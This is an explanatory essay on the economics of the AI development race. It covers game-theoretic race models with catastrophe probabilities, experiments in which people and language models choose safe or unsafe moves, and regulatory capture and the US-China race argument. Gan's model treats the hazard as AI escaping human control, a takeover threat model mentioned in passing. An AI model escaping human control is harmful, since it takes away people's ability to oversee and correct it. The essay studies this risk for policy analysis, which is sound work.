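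It would accept the month's delay only if everyone delaying cut the hazard by more than 8.25%, which is three times 2.75%. That is 33 times the threshold the group would use. The gap comes from the contest for the prize and from what Gan calls the hazard externality, in which each developer counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates.

Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets one research share for every developer:

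| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

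Even with a research share of 0.06%, each developer ends up using more than three times as much computing for research as it would have used on the first day of the race, because computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months.

The common rule is still the one developers would choose together for their own benefit. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which is a reason to go even slower, and the benefit to customers of getting better models sooner, which is a reason to go faster. The externality in Gan's model falls on the other developers, so it is much narrower than the harm to hospitals and their patients in the earlier example.

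### Slowing down alone, or sharing everything

If only one developer adopts the 0.06% share in Gan's model, its two rivals slow down from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. By Gan's formulas, the restrained developer's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in a hundred, so few companies would volunteer.

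When one developer shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with the rest of what the developers have at stake. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer a more hopeful model, in which rivals respond to a credible commitment to safety by slowing down too, and all the firms can end up better off.

If every developer had to use 25% of its computing for safety instead of 5%, the race would become less dangerous, so each would put more into capability research. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if developers also followed a common rule on speed. This is part of why Gan expects the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, to leave the speed of the race unchanged.

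Surprisingly, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without the rule. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also move everyone forward, so each would bear the full danger its own work added.

This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because in their model a team learns how strong its rivals are without gaining any of their abilities, whereas in Gan's it gets the research itself. A league table of AI models gives developers only the first kind of information.

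Real publication would fall well short of the ideal. Gan notes that any lag gives the developer that publishes a head start, that developers could keep some research secret, and that foreign rivals would also read the findings. The model also covers only the danger of AI escaping human control, and leaves out criminals, who could use published capabilities as easily as a competitor could.

### What Gan's numbers rest on

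The 18 months in Gan's result and the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that this is their best choice. From these assumptions, the model calculates how long the same developers would take under a common rule and how much danger they would face, for comparison with the race.

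The comparison depends heavily on how dangerous full speed is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 4%, so the race adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Gan can't fit the contest if that probability is below about 12%, because developers would already choose more than 50% research without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5% to 10%, though those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed. Gan also can't fit the contest for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months.

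The share of the risk reduction credited to ending the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the possible improvement. If developers first have to count all the hazard from their own research, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only the remaining 39% of the improvement. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The contest raises a developer's threshold from 0.25% to 2.75%, and the externality triples it to 8.25%. Removing only the contest leaves 0.75%, while removing only the externality leaves 2.75%.

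Gan therefore reports the average of the two orders, in which the contest accounts for 65% of the effect. In the case with a 25% risk, the contest's average share is 44%, so the externality matters slightly more. In the 75% case, removing either the contest or the externality alone would prevent more than half of the danger. A policy that fully addressed only one of them, such as making developers answer for all the danger they create, could still reduce the danger a great deal.

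In Gan's model, developers also choose one research share and keep it for the whole period. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed or pause at any time. A real company can respond to a rival's release within weeks, which could either intensify a race or make it easier to stop.

### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as competing companies. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player got 1 point for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

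The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points. If they were level, the two split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

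In the 60% group, Safe is the better choice in an average game of nine rounds against a rival who always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe earns 9 points and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who always plays Unsafe earns 21.6 points and the whole prize, or 121.6, but has a 60% chance of losing it all, so the expected payoff is 48.6.

If the rival always plays Unsafe, playing Unsafe is the better choice. A Safe player falls behind and ends with 5.4 points, while an Unsafe player ties and earns 68 points before accounting for the risk and 27.2 after. Each player does best by matching the other's choice, but both would earn more than twice as much if both played Safe than if both played Unsafe.

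| Maximum setback risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59.0 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59.0 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

In the 10% group, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. Unsafe is therefore the sensible choice there, and only the other two groups face a real dilemma.

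The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People in the 90% group played Unsafe about as often as people in the 60% group, and a separate test of each person's taste for risk didn't predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, did play Unsafe more often.

The clearest other pattern in the choices of the 338 participants was imitation. A participant's odds of playing Unsafe more than doubled in the round after a rival had played it. A race to the bottom would start this way, and the imitation is consistent with the payoffs in the 60% group.

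The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were further ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Since the researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, a new experiment would have to confirm them.

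The experiment also can't show that competition itself made people act less safely, because every participant had a rival and no group played alone for comparison. A setback from playing Unsafe could hurt only the player who chose it, so the game leaves out the harm to others that makes the AI race a public concern. The results do suggest that a developer's caution may depend on what it sees its rivals do, even when its own risk stays the same.

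### Language models playing the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the game with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of choices didn't resemble the human ones.

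In a comprehension test on the game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When given the arithmetic for each choice, it played Unsafe 61% of the time, up from 52%. A model that plays Safe may therefore be reacting more to the word "safe" than to the payoffs.

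Races with three to five models showed no consistent effect of adding competitors. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind (33% of the time) than when it was leading (20%). But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe less often when behind (50%) than when leading (63%). Because a sentence about the executive's character can reverse the result, these simulations are poor evidence for how a company's board would behave.

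### Safety that customers pay for

In all the race models above, safety slows a developer down. But customers also want some kinds of safety, so competition can increase investment in it. If customers' demand for safe products outweighed the time that precautions take, teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could raise their scores by taking more precautions, and they would compete to be safer.

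*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market closer to this, in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In one example, travel agencies use the model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or a regulator fines it. The agency can reduce these accidents by paying for more safety training.

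Tsoy finds that competition generally leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Tsoy's formulas imply that, with four firms whose products are moderately good substitutes, half of what a firm gains by cutting its own accident costs comes out of its rivals' profits. A cartel maximising joint profits would spend less on safety because it would not count that half as a gain.

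Fiercer competition also shrinks the firms' profits, and with them the return on safety training, so total safety spending can fall. Tsoy's result is relative to what the industry would choose if it acted as one company, and doesn't mean that more competition always brings more safety.

The provider, which corresponds to a frontier developer, may invest too little in safety, even when the firms that use its model would collectively be willing to pay for more. Its safety work helps all of these firms, but it has to bargain with each one separately and captures only part of the benefit. Tsoy also finds that the provider invests more if firms pay a flat subscription than if they pay by the token. Developers mostly charge their business customers by the token.

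The main version of the model has only one provider, so it contains no race between developers. It also excludes catastrophic risks and covers smaller, more frequent errors that extra training data can reduce. Tsoy's account of firms and Gan's account of developers can therefore both be right, because they concern different harms.

Competition should push developers to fix faults that their customers notice and suffer from, possibly faster than a monopolist would. A bank, for example, can switch developers if a model leaks its clients' data or gets its sums wrong. The bank has much less reason to care whether the model would help a stranger break into a hospital's computers, because the model works just as well for the bank either way. It may even be annoyed if a safeguard against hackers blocks its security staff.

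Customers are even worse at judging the risk of a rare catastrophe. A model with a one in a thousand chance of causing one looks the same in daily use as a model with no such chance, so a developer that removes the danger has nothing to show buyers. If that work took three months, customers would see only that a rival's model came out first. Outside tests could reveal some of these differences, but buyers would still have to care enough about harm to other people to pay for the safer model.

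Some safety work protects against both the harms that customers see and the harms they don't. A developer that learns to make its models follow instructions reliably has a better product and perhaps a less dangerous one. But a large safety budget isn't good evidence on its own that competition leaves the public well protected. If most of the money goes toward preventing leaks, errors and embarrassing answers, a developer could outspend all its rivals on safety and still do little about the harms its customers never see.

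## Which rules a racing company would oppose and which it would support

Customers rarely pay a developer to prevent harm to strangers, but a law can require every developer to do it. A company that would never slow down alone may welcome such a law, because its rivals would have to slow down too.

### Two companies and one delay

Suppose Company A and Company B each expect to earn $10 billion from a new model. Each can release it on time or wait three months for more testing. As in the first example of a three-month delay, waiting costs a company $0.5 billion in late sales, plus $2.5 billion in business lost to its rival if the rival doesn't wait. A company that releases on time bears $1 billion of the harm that testing would have prevented.

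| Earnings, $ billion, illustrative | B releases on time | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A releases on time | A 9, B 9 | A 11.5, B 7 |
| A waits | A 7, B 11.5 | A 9.5, B 9.5 |

If B releases on time, A earns $9 billion by doing the same and $7 billion by waiting. If B waits, A earns $11.5 billion by releasing on time and $9.5 billion by waiting. A therefore earns more by releasing on time whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies release on time without a rule and earn $9 billion each, although both would earn more if both waited.

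A law that makes both companies wait raises each one's earnings to $9.5 billion, so both should support it. A law that binds only A leaves it with $7 billion, so A should fight it. A would most like a law that binds only B. A company can therefore want regulation in general and still fight hard over which companies a particular bill covers.

Governments sometimes burden one company alone. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contractual limits on military use of its models, and the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI then announced its own deal with the Pentagon, according to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group.

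A company in this position can also ask for a rule that applies to every company while declining to slow down alone. When AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, none of them named a model that would be released later as a result, as Eric Hal Schwartz pointed out in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* (2026). According to the table, both sincere and insincere companies would do this, so it is weak evidence about their motives.

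*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds a similar pattern in its two-firm model. In a middle range of danger, both firms earn more if they slow down together, but neither can secure that outcome by slowing down first. When the danger is low enough, both prefer to race.

### Changing one number at a time

Small changes to the example can reverse a company's position.

**One company is ahead.** Suppose A's lead brings it $1 billion that B would otherwise earn, so A earns $10 billion from the race and B earns $8 billion. If every new model has to wait three months, A still releases first and keeps its lead, and both companies gain. If the rule instead sets a ceiling on capability, A has to stop there while B catches up. Both then earn $9.5 billion, so A loses $0.5 billion and B gains $1.5 billion. The leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* faces the same problem, since it has to pause while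 its rival closes the gap. If safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing.

**Compliance has a fixed cost.** If audits and security staff cost every developer $0.4 billion, A and B still gain slightly from the rule. A small developer that expects to earn $0.3 billion would lose money and close.

If a foreign rival is exempt and takes $1 billion from each company during the wait, A and B are worse off with the rule. They break even if the rival takes $0.5 billion from each.

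| Change | Company | No rule, $ billion | Rule, $ billion | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A or B | 9.0 | 9.5 | Support |
| A leads, and every model waits three months | A | 10.0 | 10.5 | Support |
| | B | 8.0 | 8.5 | Support |
| A leads, and a ceiling lets B catch up | A | 10.0 | 9.5 | Oppose |
| | B | 8.0 | 9.5 | Support |
| Fixed cost of $0.4 billion | A or B | 9.0 | 9.1 | Support |
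| | Small developer | 0.3 | Closes | Oppose |
| Exempt foreign rival takes $1 billion from each | A or B | 9.0 | 8.5 | Oppose |

Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues that China's success with open-weight models shows that any pledge to scale back deployment is futile. In this example, that argument implies that the exempt rival would take well over $0.5 billion from each company.

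### Stigler and regulatory capture

A company may also want a rule because the rule protects it from competition. Regulation shaped to serve the regulated companies instead of the public is called regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit.

Stigler's explanation depends on who has a reason to lobby. Suppose a rule gives ten companies $100 million each and costs 100 million customers $15 each. The customers lose $1.5 billion in total, which is more than the $1 billion the companies gain. But each company will pay for lobbyists to protect its $100 million, while hardly any customers will write to a legislator over $15.

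According to Stigler, an industry may seek subsidies, fixed prices, barriers to new companies or limits on substitute products. A licensing scheme could protect a leading AI developer from new companies, and a ban on open-weight models would remove a cheap substitute for its products.

American airlines are a standard example of regulatory capture that keeps competitors out. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) recounts that the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly which routes and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier, meaning a major long-distance airline. Capture can also weaken the enforcement of safety rules. The Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes how the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw drilling in American waters, accepted gifts from oil companies and rubber-stamped inspection reports before the Deepwater Horizon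 explosion killed eleven workers in 2010.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists several features of AI that make regulatory capture more likely: fast innovation, concentrated resources and companies that know much more than their regulators. Capture can happen without bribery, because legislators who know they lack expertise ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that large technology firms have often used existing rules to their advantage without asking for new barriers to entry.

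### Raising rivals' costs

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might support a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the leading company's cost per unit and $5 to its rivals', and the market price rises by $3. The leading company then makes $2 more on each unit it still sells. This can work even if the rivals stay in business. Salop and Scheffman cite a coal industry case in which an industry-wide wage agreement could do more harm to small mines that relied on manual labour than to large mechanised ones.

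The fixed cost in the two-company example could have a similar effect. Suppose five small developers each expect to earn $0.3 billion, so the $0.4 billion cost of compliance closes all of them. If A and B split the small developers' business evenly, each gains $0.75 billion, and A's earnings under the rule rise from $9.1 billion to $9.85 billion.

A would even support a rule that did nothing for safety. If the rule required $0.4 billion of paperwork but no testing or delay, A would still bear its $1 billion of harm. But it would take over its share of the small developers' business and earn $9.35 billion, more than the $9 billion it earns in the race.

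### Preferring one national rule

A company that would prefer no rule at all may support a mild one to avoid a harsher one. Suppose company A sees a 30% chance that Congress will pass a harsh law costing it $5 billion, an expected loss of $1.5 billion. A would be better off supporting a mild law that costs it $0.8 billion and rules out the harsh one.

State laws create a similar incentive. If ten states each require a separate audit costing $100 million, a developer pays $1 billion, while a single national audit might cost $100 million. Pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, is therefore valuable to a developer even if the national standard is fairly strict.

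Predictability also affects which rules a racing company would support. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. A developer with data centres to pay for can plan around a three-month test that applies to every new model, but not around an order that arrives after launch.

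### Predictions by rule and company

The same incentives suggest how different kinds of company would respond to each type of rule. The investor in the table backs many start-ups, not just one leading developer.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Open-model developer | Chip maker | Investor in start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Support | Support if cheap | Accept if cheap | Indifferent | Accept with exemptions |
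| Testing before release | Support if quick and common | Support if it binds mainly the leader | Oppose | Mostly indifferent | Oppose |
| Liability | Oppose unless capped | Oppose, less strongly | Oppose strongly | Mildly oppose | Prefer liability for users |
| Licensing | Support if sure of a licence | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |
| Speed limits | Oppose if rivals can catch up | Support a ceiling above its own level | Support a ceiling above its own level | Oppose | Oppose |
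| Limits on open models | Support | Depends on its own releases | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |

A **disclosure** rule adds little burden for a leader that already publishes safety reports, and followers can learn from what it publishes. The leader would probably be less willing to support the rule if it required details that would help a rival copy its model.

Testing is harder for an open-model developer to accept. The developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards, so a regulator might want tests on modified versions as well as the original.

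**Liability** would end the prisoner's dilemma in the two-company example, but the companies should usually oppose it anyway. Testing would prevent $10 billion of expected harm from each model. If developers had to pay for all that harm, each would wait to test its model even if its rival released on time. But suppose a tested model would still cause $2 billion of harm, none of which the developer pays for today. Under full liability, each company would then earn $7.5 billion, less than it earns in the race. A large company also has more to lose in court, because a small one can't pay out more than it owns.

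**Licensing** appeals to a leading company that expects to get its licence quickly while smaller competitors wait, but much less to one that distrusts the officials who would issue it. The orders of June 2026 gave Anthropic and OpenAI reason to worry about those officials.

**Speed limits** divide leaders and followers, as the capability ceiling example shows. Chip makers would probably oppose them because slower progress gives developers less reason to buy new chips. Leaders also have a reason to oppose limits that preserve their lead, since even a delay that applies to every company is expensive in a fast-growing market.

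**Limits on open models** would remove a cheap alternative to the leaders' products. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a capability index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and favours open models, also reported that the US government had considered a ban and rejected it. When Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the company's decision to keep its models closed, he said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Fortune, 2023).

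A national ban on open models would also leave foreign ones available. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz says 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. Chip makers also have reason to oppose a ban, because they would rather sell to thousands of companies running open models than to a few giants that can bargain over prices or design their own chips.

The investor a16z's preferred alternative is to "regulate use, not development". Such a rule might penalise a bank that uses AI to discriminate against borrowers but leave the training of the model alone. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues similarly from the open-source side that safety rules on development would centralise power. Rules on use could still be costly for start-ups that sell AI applications, and they do little about a model that is dangerous before anyone has put it to a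 regulated use.

These categories are only a rough guide. Anthropic and OpenAI are both leaders, but Anthropic stands alone in nearly every AI policy fight, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reported that Joe Lonsdale warned in September 2026 that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly, even though he is an investor in Anthropic and should gain from rules that protect it. Lonsdale also co-founded the software company Palantir, so he has other business interests to consider.

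### The capture objection

Critics on the right and left suspect that leading developers want regulation because it would protect them. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, warned in 2023 of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups. The podcast episode *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) covered the push to restrict open models and what would follow if a handful of frontier developers came to dominate. Ben Horowitz, a16z's other co-founder, argued that open models are critical for security, innovation and competition.

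The technology writer Cory Doctorow also worries about dominant companies but has a very different view of government. *Meta's new top EU regulator is contractually prohibited from saying mean things*, a post on the blog Pluralistic, criticises right-wing economists who treat regulatory capture as inevitable and conclude that governments should abolish regulation. Doctorow would instead stop companies from growing more powerful than the state. *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, a post from April 2026, calls worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He thinks the urgent danger is corporations that already control legislatures, agencies and courts.

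The capture objection doesn't depend on Doctorow's doubts about AI, because companies can use a real danger to get a rule that suits them. The economic theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" describes this. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they gained customers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. In a podcast interview covered by Fortune (2023), Andreessen similarly charged that bad-faith actors had co-opted legitimate concerns about AI.

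Dario Amodei's main reply is that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt developers below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). In the fixed-cost example, exempting the five small developers would keep them in business and cost A the $0.75 billion it would have gained from their closure, so a company seeking regulatory capture shouldn't want that exemption.

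But thresholds are only a partial answer. A small developer that wants to build a frontier model will eventually exceed them, and the leader loses little when a rule exempts companies that pose no threat to it. Regulators can also change the thresholds. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* discusses a 2026 federal bill whose full licensing scheme applied only above very large revenue and spending thresholds. An early reader concluded that the bill wouldn't kill open-source AI but noted that the regulator could change those limits.

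Others think thresholds are too lenient on large companies. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, points out that OpenAI's calls for regulation tend to cover only AGI or models above some threshold, which leaves out everything the company already sells.

Capture can produce rules that are too weak as well as too strict. For *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who mostly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that put some goals ahead of others. In 15 interviews, experts raised concerns about agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss. In ten, they raised industry influence over academic research. Anyone worried about this kind of capture would want a stronger regulator with its own experts,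 which is nearly the opposite of what a16z wants.

A rule also isn't bad just because a company supports it for selfish reasons. Kahn compares AI with restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but the public is better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. In the two-company example, A gains $0.5 billion from a testing rule that prevents $10 billion of harm from its model. It also gains from the paperwork rule, which prevents no harm. A's motive is the same in both cases, so a legislator has to judge the rule itself.

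Kahn's comparison is weaker for frontier AI, where the market has only a few leaders. A rule that closed 100 restaurants in San Francisco would barely affect competition there, but a rule that stopped a single new frontier developer could reduce it a great deal. A bad model could also do much more harm than a bad sandwich, so preventing that harm may justify losing some competition.

### Telling the motives apart

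Companies can support the same bill because they think it will make AI safer, hurt their competitors or prevent something worse. How a company would respond to changes in the bill depends on which of these motives it has.

| Evidence | Sincere support | Capture | Pre-emptive bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill exempts small, low-risk rivals | Accepts the exemption | Resists it | Mostly indifferent |
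| The bill costs the company more than its rivals | May still support it | Opposes it | Supports it only if the alternative is worse |
| The threat of a harsher law disappears | Continues to support the bill | Continues to support the bill | Loses interest |
| The sponsor drops pre-emption of state laws | May still support it | Depends on which rivals state laws hurt | Withdraws support |
| The regulator gets more money and independent experts | Supports the change | Resists losing influence | Resists tougher enforcement |

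The third row gives the clearest test of pre-emptive bargaining. In the earlier example, A accepted a mild law costing $0.8 billion because it feared a harsh one. If the chance of the harsh law fell from 30% to 5%, A's expected loss from opposing both laws would fall to $0.25 billion, so it would do better to oppose both. A company that had asked for the mild law because it wanted safer AI would have no reason to change its position.

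That test can't distinguish sincere support from an attempt at regulatory capture, because a company that benefits from a barrier to its rivals will want the barrier whether or not a harsher bill is pending. Support for a rule that burdens the company more than its competitors, such as a testing requirement that covers only the most capable model on the market, would be better evidence of sincerity. Even then, the company might expect to pass easily or to gain a reputation that outweighs the delay.

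A single company may have all three motives, and its safety staff, lawyers and investors may support a bill for different reasons. Drafts help identify these motives because they show what a company asked for before the bargaining began. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked in October 2026 and put the company on the defensive. The most revealing parts of such a draft are the exemptions, the state laws it would override and the powers it would give the regulator over the company that wrote it.

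## The claim that regulation would lose the race with China

In the two-company example, both companies stopped supporting a three-month delay once an exempt foreign rival could take more than $0.5 billion from each of them. Developers, investors and politicians make a much larger version of this point about the United States and China. Their argument has five steps:

1. The United States and China are racing to build the most powerful AI.
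2. The country that leads will gain a decisive military and economic advantage.
3. Regulation slows American developers by enough to matter.
4. China will not slow down.
5. Regulation should therefore wait until the United States has won.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, is one of the main critics of this reasoning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later".

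A company can use this argument to present its commercial interest as a national one. A law that delays a model by three months reduces the developer's sales, which worries few voters. If the country also loses three months to China, the same law looks like a threat to national security, and a legislator who supports it has to explain why. The developer wants the same early release in both cases, though its interest and the country's may coincide.

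### Who makes the argument

In March 2025, OpenAI answered a White House request for ideas on AI policy. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Lehane argued that proposed state laws would give China an advantage, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI asked for relief from the 781 AI bills state legislators had introduced that year, including pre-emption of laws like the California testing bill that Newsom had vetoed. In return, companies would cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. OpenAI also cited competition with China in arguing for the right to train on copyrighted work.

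In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Cruz wanted to "outrace [China] in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Altman testified in favour of "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to a transcript that Abiri cites. In July the White House published its plan, "Winning the Race", which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraged state AI laws.

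Investors have used the argument too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. His firm paid for a website telling Californians that the testing bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *AI: Between Two Monsters* (Douglas, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that a policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership.

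Companies draw opposite policy conclusions from the race with China. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, called controls on chip exports "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic, an AI developer, wants the controls tightened. Its representative Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Nvidia would like to sell chips to Chinese developers, and Anthropic competes with those developers. Both companies may be sincere, but the existence of a race evidently isn't enough to establish which policy would win it.

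Tech executives were also making this argument before most of the AI at issue existed. Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate appearance included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

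### China's aims

Chinese leaders describe AI as a contest. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. But the government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on using AI across industry, partly to cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer also points out that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

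The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, though their companies spend a fraction of what American developers do. A country can also be a dangerous rival without trying to build AGI. A developer that only wants better factory software may train a model that is also good at breaking into computers. The Chinese government could also change its priorities if AGI seemed close. The evidence therefore weakens the claim that both governments are racing to build AGI, but not the claim that they are rivals.

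### How large the lead is, and what it is worth

Abiri argues that no AI lead lasts long enough to justify giving up safety rules. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which model gives the better answer, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

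The gap has not kept closing at that rate, since Stanford's more recent figure is 2.7%. MMLU also exaggerates the convergence, because the best models were already near the maximum score and the others had little left to gain. Release dates can also mislead. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out 7 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5, with similar benchmark scores, but the blogger scaling01 judged in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it had not quite caught up.

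The average lag of seven months that Epoch AI reports matters more the faster AI improves. According to scaling01, the length of software task that the best models can complete, measured by how long it would take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, models with a seven-month lead can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long as their rivals can. If AI began to speed up its own development and the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks about 11 times as long. This is the best reason to think that a short lead could become decisive, even if the gap in months never grew.

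A country with a better AI model still has to turn it into economic or military power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the model that is best at mathematics while the other runs AI in more factories. Military drones also need minerals, engineers and supply lines. Bauschard accepts that a specific gap, such as cyberattacks that the other side can't detect or recover from, would be a serious advantage. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes the assumption that the contest will be over within two years, and points out that Amodei's date for transformative AI had moved from 2026–27 to 2028. A delay of about a year is weak evidence against such a forecast, but it is a reason not to treat any particular year as the last chance to regulate.

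The American advantage is much larger in computing power than in models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the computing advantage at about nine to one. The Decoder reports an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that Huawei's chips would supply 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers can narrow the gap by smuggling chips or renting computers abroad.

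Chinese developers can also copy American models, either by training a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation, or by stealing the better model. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China could take it overnight, and cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that developers were not on course to protect their models from a hostile state. Anyone who believes the second step of the argument therefore has a strong reason to want at least one kind of regulation, a binding security standard for developers. A company that skimps on security risks the country's lead as well as its own model, but faces no penalty for the risk to the country.

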